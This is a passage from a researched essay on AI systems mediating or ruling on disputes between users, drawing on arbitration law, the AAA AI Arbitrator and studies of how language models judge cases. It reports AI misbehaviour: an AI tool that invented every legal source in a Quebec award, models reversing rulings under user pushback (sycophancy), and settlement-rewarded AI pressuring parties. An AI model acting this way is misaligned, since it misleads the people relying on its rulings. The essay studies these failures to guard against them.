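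Waldman also discusses a common trick, in which a party may ask the mediator to present the party's idea as the mediator's own, since people often dislike an idea because it came from the other side. She suggests that the mediator might say "an idea emerged" and, if asked whose it was, reply "does it matter?" An AI should be more straightforward. It can put forward an idea without naming anyone, but if someone asks where it came from, it should say that it cannot discuss private conversations. It should give the same answer when the idea was its own, so that its refusal doesn't reveal the source.

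It is unclear how easily an AI could steer people into a settlement. Models tend to slant advice towards their own opinions, and Cheng and colleagues found that a flattering AI can change how people judge their own conflicts. But each of their participants dealt with an AI alone, so the results don't show how much an AI can influence two people who are also arguing with each other. In Hale and Gratch's study, sellers scored higher in disputes with more room for trade, which gives some reassurance that the AI was not simply pushing them into bad deals.

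Rewarding a mediator for settlements can turn suggestions into pressure. The human mediators in that study earned a bonus of $1.50 to $3.00 if the parties agreed, depending on how much of the possible joint gain the parties achieved, and no bonus if either side walked away. This is sensible in an experiment, but the Model Standards advise mediators against fees that depend on the result. They also forbid undermining the parties' choice to raise the settlement rate. A marketplace would recreate this incentive if it trained its AI to close as many disputes as possible to save the staff time that unresolved complaints take up. Developers should reward the AI for accurate summaries and useful options, and should not treat a refusal to settle as a failure.

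Rewarding the AI for maximising the parties' combined points would also be a mistake. With the average seller, a full refund, the removal of both reviews and an exchange of apologies give the buyer 86 points and the seller 45.4, a total of 131.4. If the refund is only partial, the buyer gets 57.5 and the seller 64.9, a total of about 122. An AI that maximised the total would push for the full refund, although the seller would get 19.5 fewer points. Adding the scores also assumes that a point is worth as much to one person as to the other, which nobody has established. The AI can help both parties see the two deals, but the choice is up to them because it means deciding who should give way.

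An AI could reasonably ask for the parties' own ideas first, then suggest several options, and give its opinion only if both parties want it. North Carolina's rules for mediators in court cases have moved towards a similar approach. According to Waldman, a 1999 statement barred mediators from giving any opinion on a proposal, but the current standards allow one as a last resort when a party asks for it.

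In the quarrel over heating, the AI might say: "You could split the bill equally, have the person at home pay for the extra daytime heating, or agree a fixed extra amount for the winter. You could also leave things as they are until the next bill. Would either of you change any of these, or add another?" If one housemate rejects an option, the AI should not keep proposing it in new words. If both ask which option it prefers, it can answer, but should give its reasons, mention the best argument for another option, and say that they are free to ignore its view. If one of them seems afraid of the other, the AI should stop trying to bring them to an agreement.

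## When may an AI decide between users' competing claims?

Some people in a dispute want to be told who is right rather than helped to reach an agreement. Whether an AI should tell them depends on what they disagree about and on whether both have asked for a ruling. Arbitrators' rules are a good guide, because arbitrators also get their power to decide from the people in dispute.

### Facts, meanings and what people deserve

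Suppose the housemates have a written agreement to "share the bills equally", and they ask the AI who is right about the heating. They may disagree about a fact, such as whether the heating was on all day in January. They may disagree about what their agreement means, such as whether "the bills" includes extra heating for someone who works from home. Or one of them may feel she deserves to pay less because she does all the cleaning.

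The AI can usually answer the factual question without anyone's permission, since either housemate could read the thermostat's log. It should report what the log shows and what it does not, such as who turned the heating on. If there is no log, the AI should say that it cannot tell, rather than believe whoever gives the more detailed account.

People can more easily disagree in good faith about what an agreement means. Appeal judges who have read the same papers often split over what a rule requires. The AI can give its own reading and the best case for the other one, but its reading is only an opinion unless both housemates have agreed to accept it as a ruling.

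Nobody can settle what a person deserves by consulting a log or contract. Under Article 28 of the UNCITRAL Model Law (UNCITRAL, 2008), arbitrators apply the law the parties chose and the terms of the contract, and may decide by their own sense of fairness only if the parties have expressly authorised it. An AI should follow the same rule. If two housemates disagree about what the cleaning is worth, it can help each explain her view, but it should give a verdict only if both ask for one.

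Real quarrels usually mix these questions, so the AI has to separate them first. *DRAssist* (Pawar, Apte and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that does this for human judges. In one Indian case, a truck owner and an insurer agreed that the policy began on 19 December 2002. The insurer thought thieves had taken the truck the day before, and the owner said they took it four days after. The system lists the agreed facts and the points in dispute, then suggests whether to accept or reject each demand. It can also make no suggestion if it finds no strong justification. Judging demands separately is useful because someone who is wrong about one demand may still be entitled to another.

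### What makes an arbitrator's decision legitimate

The Model Law was written for companies trading across borders, and most of its clauses would be excessive for a dispute over a heating bill. But each of its main safeguards suggests a condition for an AI that gives rulings.

| Article | Rule for arbitrators | Condition for an AI |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | The parties agree to arbitrate disputes about a defined legal relationship | Everyone whose claim is at stake agrees to a ruling on this question |
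| 12 | Disclose anything likely to raise justifiable doubts about impartiality or independence | Disclose earlier advice to either side, the operator's stake, and any part the AI played in the events |
| 16 and 34 | Stay within the powers given; a court can review a dispute about those powers | Decide only the question asked; if someone disputes the AI's authority, refer this to a person |
| 18 and 24 | Treat the parties equally, give each a full opportunity to present a case, and pass on what each submits | Hear both before deciding, and rely on nothing that one of them cannot see |
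| 28 | Apply the chosen law and the contract; decide by fairness only with express permission | Apply the users' own agreement, and judge what people deserve only if all of them ask |
| 31 | Give written reasons, unless the parties agree otherwise | Identify the evidence and the point that decided the matter |
| 33 | Correct slips in calculation or typing on request | Correct slips openly, but do not reopen the ruling just because the loser complains |
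| 34 | A court can set the decision aside on limited grounds | A named person can cancel the ruling, and the AI does nothing that this person could not undo |

The scheduling agent fails the first condition because neither manager agreed to let it choose between them. Their employer can still give it a rule, such as putting client meetings first, and the agent then acts on the employer's authority, not as an arbitrator. Without such a rule, it should refer the clash to someone in charge of both managers. In the meantime, the agent can hold the room so that a third team does not take it, much as Article 17 lets arbitrators order the parties to keep things as they are or preserve evidence.

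If a party who has agreed to arbitrate fails to submit a defence, Article 25 lets the arbitrators continue, but they may not treat the silence as an admission. Someone who says nothing in a group chat may never have agreed to a ruling, and in that case the AI should not give one, however persuasive the other person is. An agreement can also be part of terms of service that nobody has read, which raises separate problems for consumers.

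A court can set aside an arbitration award on grounds that include an invalid agreement, no proper chance to present a case, a decision on something the parties did not submit, a procedure they did not agree to, and a conflict with public policy, but not for an ordinary mistake of fact. Business parties accept the risk of such a mistake because they want a final answer from someone they chose for good judgement. Users who ask an AI for a quick ruling have made no such choice, and the AI may repeat the same error in thousands of other disputes. The person who reviews an AI's ruling should therefore also be able to correct a plain mistake of fact.

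### The American Arbitration Association's AI arbitrator

In November 2025 the American Arbitration Association (AAA) launched an "AI Arbitrator" for two-party construction disputes that need no live witnesses. The AAA trained it on past construction awards and expert-labelled examples, according to its *AAA-ICDR AI Arbitrator Now Available for Documents-Only Construction Cases* (2025). Both sides must agree to use it.

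Under the American Arbitration Association's *AI Led Arbitration Rules* (2025), the claimant pays $2,500 and has ten business days to submit evidence and argument. The other side then has ten to respond, and the claimant ten more to reply. The case then goes through these steps:

1. The AI summarises each side's claims, exhibits and legal sources, and that side confirms or corrects the summary.
2. The AI writes an account of the whole case, with a timeline and the main issues, and both sides comment on it.
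3. A human arbitrator reviews the list of key issues, and the AI analyses each one.
4. The AI drafts an award. The human arbitrator may approve, edit or rewrite it, and then signs it.

The first step is the easiest for other AI systems to copy. The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) explains that parties often feel the arbitrator did not properly understand their evidence or arguments. If a builder claims for delay but the AI records a claim for defective work, the builder can correct this before it affects the result. An AI in a group chat could do the same by asking each housemate whether it has understood their case correctly.

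The parties can check only whether the AI understood them. According to the American Arbitration Association's *AI Arbitrator* page, they never see the AI's analyses of the key issues or its draft award. They see only the final award, so they cannot tell how much the human arbitrator changed.

Under the AAA's rules, the parties consent to a "preliminary decision" by the AI, but on its web page the AAA denies that the AI makes case decisions on its own. Which description is more accurate depends on how closely the human arbitrators check the AI's drafts. The arbitrators must disclose any conflict of interest, and the AAA will replace them if a party objects on grounds such as bias. But the AI picks them from the AAA's list, and the award is due within five business days of the parties' comments. Morgan, in *The AAA-ICDR's AI Arbitrator*, warns that human review protects the parties only if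 the arbitrators really scrutinise the drafts. The AAA could help by publishing how often its arbitrators change the result.

The AAA advertises that its AI arbitrator cuts costs by 35–45% and resolves cases 20–25% faster. According to Akin's *International Arbitration*, it has also projected that cases will take 30 to 45 days instead of 60 to 75, which would be a cut of 40–50%. These figures cannot be based on many real cases, because the AI arbitrator had not issued any awards by March 2026, partly because both sides have to agree to use it, according to Quinn Emanuel's *The AI Arbitrator* (2026). Simson (2026), in *Excitement, Tinged With Skepticism, Over AAA's AI Arbitrator*, found that many lawyers liked the idea but did not want to go first. In spring 2026 the AAA still expected to extend the tool to other kinds of case later in the year. Bloomberg Government's *Robot Arbitrators Spark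 Conflicts Over AI in Dispute Resolution* mentions consumer and employment disputes as eventual candidates.

The rules also let the parties agree at the start that the award will be advisory. Neither side can then cite it as evidence elsewhere, and neither can have a court enforce it without a further agreement. An advisory decision would be a sensible default for an AI in a group chat, because it gives the users a reasoned view that either of them can ignore.

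### An award that a court set aside

A Quebec case shows the risk of an arbitrator relying on AI without checking its output. A care provider claimed about 1.2 million Canadian dollars in back payments from the public health authority, and the arbitrator dismissed the claim because it had missed a 90-day deadline. The Quebec Superior Court set the award aside on 22 April 2026. An AI tool had invented every legal source cited in the award, according to Mayer Brown's *Canadian Court Annuls Arbitral Award for Delegation to AI* (2026).

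The invented sources were central to the arbitrator's reasoning, so the court held that he had in effect delegated the decision. The parties had chosen him and were entitled to his own judgement. But as Wolters Kluwer's *ARIHQ v Santé Québec* explains, the court did not forbid arbitrators from using AI. The award might have stood if he had checked the sources, or if they had been a minor part of it.

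The court's objection depends on what the parties agreed to. People who knowingly choose an AI-led process have accepted much more than the parties in Québec had, although Akin notes that the losing party may still argue that the arbitrator exceeded his powers by using AI. The case also shows that reasons must be verifiable, since nobody could have verified the ones in the arbitrator's award. An AI that gives a ruling should link each reason to a message, clause or document that both users can open.

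### How language models judge disputes

*Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (Suttle and Lillis, 2026) tested whether language models decide cases on their merits or are swayed by the better advocate. The study used 15 appeal cases from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland in which the judges had disagreed. Four language models wrote arguments for both sides of each case. Twenty model set-ups, some of them the same model with more or less time to reason, then read one argument for each side and chose a winner.

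Because advocates were assigned sides at random, each would have won half the time if the judge had ignored the arguments. Instead, the stronger advocate won 58–71% of the time on average, depending on the judge. When the strongest advocate faced the weakest, it won between 63% and over 90% of the time.

Some of this is desirable, since a judge who never responds to a good argument is not really hearing the parties. The cases had no agreed right answer, so the results cannot show whether the arguments led to worse decisions. The substance of the arguments seems to have mattered a little, because the same advocate won slightly more often when it had first read a summary of the arguments from the real case. But two law graduates who compared pairs of arguments agreed on the better one in only 100 of 180 pairs, so even trained people find it hard to tell a strong case from a well-presented one.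 A housemate with a good case could therefore lose because they write badly.

Suttle and Lillis also reran the trials between the strongest and weakest advocates with the parties in the opposite order. In a separate test, each model decided a case without any arguments, then read one argument against its answer. The table gives results for six of the set-ups.

| Model | Winner changed when the order changed | Usual answer given with no arguments | Changed its answer after reading the opposing argument alone | Changed its answer when the argument came as a reply to it |
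|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 11% | 92% | 7% | 10% |
| GPT-5.1 | 17% | 93% | 17% | 11% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 18% | 97% | 11% | 55% |
| DeepSeek 3.1 (reasoning) | 24% | 88% | 74% | 46% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 35% | 88% | 75% | 90% |
| GPT-5 nano (minimal reasoning) | 58% | 72% | 82% | 77% |

The order of the parties has no bearing on who is right, so even 11% is worrying, though order may not account for all of it. When given no arguments, Gemini departed from its usual answer 8% of the time, so two runs of an identical case would sometimes have produced different winners too. Claude was much steadier without arguments, so order probably did affect its decisions. Either fault means that the losing user might have won on another attempt.

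As an easy safeguard, the AI can judge the dispute several times, with each side first in half of the runs, and rule only if the same side wins every time. If the winner changes, it should tell the users that the question is too close for it to decide. The better writer would still have an advantage, because they may win in either order. Asking the AI to judge from summaries of similar length, which each side has confirmed, might reduce that advantage, but Suttle and Lillis did not test this.

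The last two columns show why an AI should not rule after hearing one side. The smaller and open models usually changed their answer when they read only the argument against it. The AAA sells a "Resolution Simulator" that predicts an outcome from one party's submission, and these results give that party reason to treat the prediction cautiously.

Claude changed its answer in 11% of trials when it only read the opposing argument, but in 55% when the same argument came from a user replying to its earlier decision. Suttle and Lillis attribute this to sycophancy. It suggests a different risk, that the loser could open a private chat after a ruling, object, and get a new ruling. The AI should show any objection to the other side before it reconsiders. The models tested date from 2025 and early 2026. Newer ones may be steadier, but an operator can run the same tests before letting a model decide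 anything.

The tone of a statement may also matter. Wu (2026), in *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?*, had 20 models play jurors in controversial American criminal cases and collected 432,000 decisions. An emotional statement by the defendant could lead to a harsher verdict, apparently because the simulated jurors took it as a sign of guilt or inconsistency. The political views Wu assigned to the jurors also strongly affected how severe they were. A model asked to be neutral may behave differently from one playing a juror, but operators should still test whether a user who is upset does worse than one who states the same facts calmly.

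Human judges have these faults too. *Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support* (2026) cites studies in which attractive defendants got lighter outcomes and asylum judges were less likely to approve a claim straight after approving another. An AI's bias alone is therefore a weak reason to prefer a human. An AI is also easier to check, because testers can give it the same case again in reverse order with no memory of the first hearing, which they can't do with a judge. But a popular model's bias could affect far more people than one judge's, because the model could favour the same kind of person everywhere it is used.

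### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act imposes stricter duties on AI systems that it classes as high-risk. These include systems that help courts research and interpret facts and law and apply the law to a case, and systems used in a similar way in alternative dispute resolution. Morgan reads this as extending to arbitration. According to the Act's recitals, which explain its purpose, the category covers systems used by dispute resolution bodies when the outcome has legal effects for the parties. An arbitration award has such effects, but an AI's opinion about a heating bill normally does not. Systems that do only narrow preparatory work, such as sorting files, can also fall outside the category.

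The provider of a high-risk system must manage its risks, document how it works, ensure that it keeps logs, and design it so that people can oversee it effectively. An organisation that uses the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary training and authority. Appointing a human arbitrator who signs whatever the AI drafts would be a poor way to meet that duty.

When the EU adopted the Act in 2024, it set these duties to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, to December 2027 at the latest. Operators should check the current timetable before relying on either date.

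### A dispute over a shared document

A writer and an illustrator are making a children's book and keep their plan in a shared document, where an AI can read the text, the comments and the history of changes. On 3 March the writer adds the line "Illustrator delivers all artwork by 1 June". The next day the illustrator comments, "Fine with this." On 20 April the writer changes "all artwork" to "all artwork, including the cover". In June there is no cover. The writer insists that the illustrator agreed to draw one, the illustrator denies it, and they ask the AI who is right.

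The AI might answer: "On 4 March the illustrator accepted the wording 'all artwork'. The writer added 'including the cover' on 20 April, and I can't find a reply to that change. I can't see your calls or emails. Did you discuss it there? You may still disagree about whether 'all artwork' already included the cover. I can give you my reading if you both want it. Would you treat it as advice or as final?"

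This answers only the factual question. The AI does not treat the illustrator's silence after 20 April as consent, since she may never have noticed the change. It also leaves the document as it is, because restoring the old wording would look like a ruling in her favour, and deleting the history would destroy the evidence.

Suppose the writer and the illustrator both want a final answer. The AI first has to disclose anything that might make them doubt its impartiality. If the writer had asked it to draft the line about artwork, it would be interpreting its own words, and the illustrator might prefer to ask an editor they both know. If neither objects, the AI summarises each person's case and asks that person to confirm the summary. The writer argues that a cover is obviously artwork. The illustrator points to a line in the budget, also from 3 March, that reads "Cover: £300, designer to be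 found".

The AI could then rule: "The illustrator did not agree on 4 March to draw the cover. The budget from the day before sets aside money for someone else to draw it, and nothing in the document shows that she accepted the later change. The strongest argument against this is that 'all artwork' would normally include a cover. If you think I have misread the budget, you can reply here, where you will both see it."

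The writer may then argue that the illustrator still deserves a smaller share of the fee because she delivered the other pictures two weeks late. This is a new claim about what she deserves, and the two of them did not ask the AI to decide it. The AI can check the delivery dates and whether the plan covers lateness. If the plan does not cover it, the AI should leave the fee to them and offer to help them talk it through.

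## When should an AI not encourage repair or settlement?

The writer and the illustrator can safely talk through their fee because they aren't afraid of each other and either could still go to court. Many disputes lack one or both of these conditions. Critics of informal justice have argued since the 1980s that settlement in such cases favours whoever is stronger. An AI that always suggests talking things over could encourage unfair settlements among far more people than any mediator meets.

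### Unequal bargaining

In *Against Settlement*, the best-known criticism, Fiss (1984) objected that supporters of settlement picture a lawsuit as a quarrel between two neighbours of roughly equal strength, when many lawsuits set an injured worker against a large company, or a member of a racial minority against a police department. The poorer side may lack the information to predict what a court would award, may need money at once, and may be unable to pay for a trial.

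The cost of a trial lowers a settlement offer even if there is no trial. Suppose a tenant would probably win £5,000 in court but would spend £2,000 that she could not recover. A landlord who knows this can offer her £3,000, and she gains nothing by refusing. Fiss admits that wealth also affects trials, but a judge can at least ask questions, call witnesses and invite outsiders to take part.

Fiss also doubted that the people who agree to a settlement always have the right to. A union president may settle to keep power within the union, and a chief executive may settle to hide something that shareholders would want to know. Finally, he argued that a settlement takes away a court's chance to interpret the law for everybody, and that the parties may make peace "while leaving justice undone".

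Moffitt (2009), in *Three Things To Be Against ("Settlement" Not Included)*, replies that settlement and litigation depend on each other. People often bargain based on what they expect a court would do, and courts enforce the deals they reach. Menkel-Meadow (1995), in *Whose Dispute Is It Anyway?*, thinks the useful question is when and how to settle. She had just spent two months mediating car accident claims in Los Angeles. Most people there seemed to want only their money, but the work brought her closer to Fiss's view because small claims kept raising public questions, such as how a jury's racial make-up would affect the value of a case.

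Moffitt keeps three of Fiss's concerns as tests for any procedure, including a trial. The procedure should deal with imbalances of power, limit the harm that self-serving representatives do, and leave people real access to a court. An AI can turn these tests into questions before it recommends a settlement to a tenant, for example. What happens to her if she refuses? If she is also signing for her flatmates, have they agreed? Can she still sue, and by what date? The AI should help her find free legal advice and a realistic estimate of what her claim is worth before it helps her accept an offer.

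The loss of a public judgment when a case settles is harder for an AI to act on. Fiss did not want to force anyone to litigate, and it would be wrong for an AI to push a tenant into a lawsuit for the sake of other tenants. The AI can mention that a ruling might help them and leave the decision to her.

### Prejudice in informal settings

Richard Delgado and co-authors argued in *Fairness and Formality*, a year after Fiss, that people are more likely to act on prejudice in private, loosely structured meetings than in a courtroom, where rules and ceremony remind them to treat everyone equally. Delgado (2017) reports in *The Unbearable Lightness of Alternative Dispute Resolution* that large controlled studies later confirmed this, finding that minorities, women and the poor got better results in court, even after accounting for the higher costs.

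By 2017 researchers had tried at least 38 times to test whether mediation and arbitration produce different outcomes by sex, race or class, and their results conflicted. Many of the samples were small and the methods weak. We therefore do not know whether informal procedures are generally worse for disadvantaged groups, and an AI has no good grounds for telling a user that they are fairer.

A chat with an AI is a very informal procedure, with no public gallery or rules of evidence. A developer can add some formality by having the AI ask both people the same questions, write down its reasons, and mention the formal route to everyone. The AI should not recommend court to one user and a friendly talk to another because of what it guesses about their backgrounds.

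### Small print and secret settlements

Delgado also describes how companies spread mandatory arbitration through small-print clauses in contracts for student loans, medical services and information technology. A student who cannot get a loan without accepting the clause has not chosen arbitration as freely as two construction firms might. Defenders of arbitration can reply that a court is often no use to her either. Fiss himself notes that lawyers paid a share of the winnings take only certain kinds of case, so an arbitrator may be the only person who hears her claim.

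If she asks an AI about such a clause, it should not tell her that the clause settles the matter. Some clauses let people opt out for a short time or still use small claims courts, and some countries limit the use of these clauses against consumers. The AI can read the clause with her, point out any exceptions, and suggest she ask an adviser whether the clause binds her. Operators could easily misuse such clauses by writing into their terms that their own AI will decide every dispute. They should instead ask users for consent after a dispute arises, and users should lose nothing by refusing.

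Secrecy is another problem with some settlements. Menkel-Meadow summarises the philosopher David Luban's argument that secret settlements deprive the public of the facts as well as the result. A company that pays each injured customer to keep quiet can go on selling the product that injured them. Menkel-Meadow answers that many settlements are public, and that some get as much attention as any published judgment. Privacy can also protect the harmed person, who may not want her employer to read about her injury.

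An AI that helps someone with a settlement should explain what a confidentiality clause would stop them from doing. They might agree to keep the sum secret but refuse to give up their freedom to warn other customers or talk to a regulator. When an AI handles complaints for a company, only the company can see all the conversations. Someone there has to check them for repeated harms, because refunding customers one by one can hide a dangerous fault.

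### Domestic and sexual violence

Objections to restorative meetings are most serious where one person has abused another. The abuser may use the meeting to regain control. The victim may agree to the meeting or the terms out of fear. A private agreement may also treat a crime as a problem in the relationship.

The Istanbul Convention, the Council of Europe's treaty on violence against women and domestic violence, bans mandatory alternative dispute resolution for all the forms of violence it covers (Radanova, Korsakovienė and Krychyna, 2024). The ban covers only compulsory processes, so a victim who wants a meeting can still have one if a service can hold it safely.

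There is some evidence that restorative methods can help even here. *Restorative Justice for Domestic Violence Offenders* reports a randomised trial in Utah that compared a standard treatment programme for offenders with the same programme plus restorative circles. Over 24 months, the combined programme reduced new arrests by 53% and the severity of offences by 52%. The report concludes that the results challenge the assumption that victims should be forbidden to take part in treatment.

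Arrests are an imperfect measure of violence because victims do not report all of it. The circles were also part of a supervised treatment programme. The trial is therefore not evidence that a chatbot should advise a woman to contact the man who hit her.

### How facilitators assess risk

Shapland, Buchan and colleagues interviewed 30 experienced facilitators from eleven European jurisdictions for *Mitigating risk in restorative justice* (2024). Twenty had handled sexual assaults, and sixteen had handled cases with known domestic abuse.

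The facilitators usually begin with information from whoever referred the case, such as a police report or a social worker's notes. They then meet each person separately and ask what that person wants from the process and what worries them. With permission, they may also speak to a therapist or a support agency. They try to meet everyone who will attend, since a protective relative can take over a meeting. They plan where people will sit, how they will leave and where they can take a break, and they contact participants again within about a week after the meeting.

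None of the facilitators used a statistical risk score, and they found the type of offence less informative than one might expect. They looked more closely when the people had a previous relationship, one had dominated the other, or the harm had severely affected the victim. They stopped when the offender denied responsibility, anyone used threats or coercion, or somebody was too unwell or intoxicated to communicate. One Danish facilitator was most cautious about domestic violence because "that's where the power imbalance is so invisible".

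Refusing a meeting also carries risks. A facilitator in Northern Ireland described victims of domestic violence and sexual crime who had wanted a restorative process but were told it was impossible, which left their questions unanswered. The study shows how much facilitators try to find out before two people meet, but it relies on their accounts of their own work, so it cannot show that their methods prevent harm.

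An AI in a text chat knows very little about a person's situation. Facilitators worried that video calls show only part of a room, and text shows none of it. A woman's partner may be standing behind her, may read the conversation later, or may be the one typing. The AI has no police report, cannot call her social worker and has never met her partner. Warning signs in her messages are a good reason to stop encouraging contact, but contact may be unsafe even without them. An AI should never assure her that a meeting will be safe, and if there has been violence, it should leave that assessment to a trained facilitator.

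### When to stop encouraging contact

The facilitators' reasons for stopping, together with the criticisms of settlement, suggest the following signs.

| Sign in the conversation | What the AI should stop encouraging | Where it should point |
|---|---|---|
| Fear, violence, threats, stalking, or control of someone's money, phone or movements | Any contact, including an apology or a "calm talk" | Emergency services if the danger is immediate; otherwise a specialist abuse service, and the police if the person wants them |
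| A request for no contact, a block or a court order | Messages to the person who wants to be left alone, even through friends | A lawyer, if there is something that the two must still arrange |
| The wrongdoer denies the harm or blames the harmed person | A joint meeting or a search for middle ground | A formal complaint or a court |
| Blackmail, fraud or publication of someone's private details | Bargaining with the wrongdoer | The police, and the bank or platform involved |
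| Pressure to sign quickly, or a deal affecting someone's home, job, children or serious injury | Accepting the offer | A lawyer or free advice service, with a warning about any deadline for going to court |
| Signs that the same thing has happened to other people | A settlement that requires silence | A regulator, a public ombudsman or a lawyer |

The second row often concerns a user who wants to make amends. A man may ask for help with a letter to a former girlfriend who has blocked him on every app. The letter may be sincere, but she has already made clear she does not want to hear from him. The AI should decline to help him reach her, but it can talk with him about what he did and how to avoid doing it again.

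Even good advice can be risky for a person in danger if somebody else reads it. The AI should ask early whether she can talk privately, and mention that the conversation may stay on her device or account. It should not insist that she go to the police, because she may have reasons to fear what happens after a report. If she wants to meet the man who harmed her, the AI should take the wish seriously and help her look for a restorative service with experience of such cases.

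A developer could write the rule like this: "If a user describes fear, threats, violence or control, do not suggest contact, compromise, apology or forgiveness. Ask whether the user is safe and can talk privately. Offer specialist help and let the user choose."

This rule will sometimes apply where it shouldn't. A user who writes "my sister will kill me" about a broken vase does not need an abuse helpline, so the AI should ask what the user means when that is unclear. In an ordinary quarrel, the AI can keep helping people talk.

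### Apologies in online communities

Online communities offer some evidence of what happens when people try restorative methods through text. For *Addressing Interpersonal Harm in Online Gaming Communities*, Xiao, Jhaver and Salehi (2023) interviewed two restorative justice facilitators and 23 players of Overwatch, a team shooting game. The players included victims, offenders and volunteer moderators, and were asked to imagine a victim-offender meeting about a real incident.

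Many victims would have joined a meeting if the offender truly wanted to repair the harm. Some wanted to know why it had happened, and some wanted an apology or a promise to change. Others were tired of the matter or thought it too trivial. A transgender player declined because she did not think one meeting could fix such a deep-rooted prejudice.

Offenders were much less interested. Of the six players who said they had harmed others, only one wanted to repair the relationship. Some preferred to take their punishment, and others wanted to use the meeting to prove that the victim was at fault. One player said, "People aren't going to apologize. This isn't the real world." A banned player could also open another account.

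The moderators' power was another obstacle. One moderator had banned a player for cheating and tried to talk with him about the effect on others, but the player offered the moderator coaching, hoping to get the ban lifted. Moderators are also unpaid, and one team could already spend five or six hours in meetings before banning somebody. An AI could take over some of this work, but it could not make offenders willing to repair the harm. If it could suspend accounts, players would have the same reason to say whatever they thought would protect theirs.

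Doan and Seering (2025), in *The Design Space for Online Restorative Justice Tools*, built a tool to make the process easier. Their ApoloBot runs on Discord, a chat platform organised into separate communities. It works in five steps:

1. A moderator mutes the offender and tells the bot who the victim is.
2. The bot asks the victim privately whether they want an apology.
3. If they do, the bot invites the offender to write one.
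4. The moderator checks the apology and passes it on if it is suitable.
5. If the victim accepts it, the moderator can lift the mute early.

If anyone declines or time runs out, the offender stays muted for the original period. Doan and Seering interviewed 16 moderators, six of whom installed the bot for four weeks. Only two used it, because the other four had no suitable cases. One of the two noticed that people who had apologised got on normally afterwards, while those who had only been muted tended to stay unfriendly. These are one moderator's impressions of a few cases, and the study did not interview the victims or offenders.

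Moderators thought the bot suited jokes that had caused unintended offence, or criticism that had turned into insults. They considered it unsuitable for physical threats, scams and doxxing (publishing someone's private details), where a conversation could make things worse and the police might have to step in. They also saw little use for it where people only drop in to ask a technical question, or where it is unclear who the victim and offender are.

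The design has weaknesses that an AI could make worse. An offender can shorten the mute by apologising, so the apology is weak evidence of remorse, and it could be even weaker if a language model wrote it. The victim's answer also decides whether the mute ends early, which gives the offender's friends a reason to press the victim to forgive. One moderator warned that a victim who asks for an apology and gets no reply may feel worse than before.

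Doan and Seering let either side refuse because forced forgiveness would take away the victim's choice and forced remorse would produce insincere apologies. An AI should also allow refusal, and it should go further by asking the harmed person once whether they want an apology, accepting "no" or silence, and not letting their answer affect the penalty. It also should not tell them that forgiving will help them heal.

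### Cultural difference

In the Māori and First Nations traditions behind restorative justice, repairing a harm often involves the wider family and community. New Zealand's family group conferences, which a 1989 law introduced for young offenders, draw on Māori practice and include relatives in the decision. An AI that tells a user to "just message him directly" treats the quarrel as being between two individuals. In some families, an aunt or an elder would normally speak first, and a direct message would cause further offence.

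Apologies also vary between cultures. In Japanese, "sumimasen" can express thanks or acknowledge that someone has gone to some trouble, without admitting fault. An AI that translates it as "I'm sorry" may make the speaker seem to admit fault. Elsewhere, people may expect a wrongdoer to name the wrong openly, and may see a softer phrase as evasive.

Research gives developers little help in choosing a default. Most of the players Xiao and colleagues interviewed were English speakers from Western cultures, and all the ApoloBot moderators spoke English. Shapland and colleagues found that facilitators in different jurisdictions described risk in very similar ways, but they all worked in Europe. The Canberra results for Aboriginal offenders suggest how much harm a process can do when it doesn't suit the participants.

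An AI should not guess a user's customs from a name or a language, since people from the same place disagree about manners. It can ask, "How would someone in your family usually raise this, and who else should be involved?" The answer can change who speaks, how direct the message is, and whether an apology comes in words, a visit or a gift, but each person should still be free to refuse. If the user says that her aunt should speak to her cousin first about an unpaid loan, the AI can help her decide what to ask the aunt to say. If the aunt tells the user to forgive a husband who beats her, the AI should not help the aunt persuade her.

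## How could rules drawn from these practices be tested?

A developer who tells a model to hear both housemates, or not to encourage contact after violence, still has to find out whether the model behaves any better. The simplest useful experiment gives one model the same disputes under three sets of instructions:

1. no added rule
2. a short plain instruction, such as "Be fair, honest and kind to everyone involved"
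3. rules drawn from the codes

The borrowed rules should be compared with the plain instruction as well as with no instruction, since almost any sensible advice might help. If they do no better than the plain instruction, the codes add little and the developer need not adapt them. With a larger budget, the developer could also test general advice of the same length, written by someone who has never read the codes. This would show whether any gain comes from the codes or just from longer instructions.

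Earlier comparisons of short and detailed instructions do not clearly predict the result. In *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI*, Kundu, Bai and colleagues (2023) trained models on a single principle, roughly "do what's best for humanity". This alone made the largest models harmless assistants, though longer lists of principles gave finer control over particular harms. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) warns that a model fills in the meaning of a vague principle from its training data, in ways that are hard to detect before people use the model. For example, a model could easily come to treat being "kind" as agreeing with the user.

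*Domain-Specific Constitutional AI* (2025) reports a similar three-way comparison for a mental health chatbot. The model's total score on five guidelines was 13.74 with no principles, 18.29 with vague ones and 24.08 with specific ones. Making two of the four specific principles vague lowered the score to 19.45. This is evidence for specific principles, but a different model scored 19.92 with no principles, so changing the model helped more than adding vague principles did.

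Written rules can only help where a model has room to improve. In *MedConstBench* (2026), ten models answered medical ethics cases under four constitutions. Their scores for respecting patients' autonomy and for justice changed the most, while those for acting in the patient's interest were already high and hardly changed. Similarly, if a model already listens to both sides when housemates argue, a rule telling it to do so will look useless. Testers therefore need cases that the model often gets wrong without the rules.

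The closest parallel to the proposed experiment concerns sycophancy. Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (2026), in *FIGS*, wrote 500 scenarios in which a simulated user pressures a model over five messages. They scored two kinds of failure separately: flattering the user or giving way without good reason, and ignoring or distorting what the user had said about their feelings and circumstances. They tested eight models with an ordinary prompt and with one that put accuracy first. They also tested four of these models with a prompt that asked for both accuracy and proportionate warmth. The table shows the failure rates for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

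| Prompt | Flattered or gave way | Ignored or distorted what the user shared |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 64.4% | 5.5% |
| Accuracy first | 7.4% | 41.8% |
| Accuracy and warmth | 24.9% | 0.9% |

A test that measured only sycophancy would have favoured the accuracy prompt, but even a three-sentence version of that prompt made three of four models worse at acknowledging users' feelings. Rules against taking sides could have the same effect, so a test of them should also measure how well models acknowledge feelings.

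Pulipaka and colleagues warn that they tuned the third prompt against the criteria they used to score it, so its success may not carry over to other tests. To avoid this, the people who adapt the codes should not see the test cases beforehand. The plain instruction also needs real effort, because a careless one would be too easy to beat.

### Rules precise enough to score

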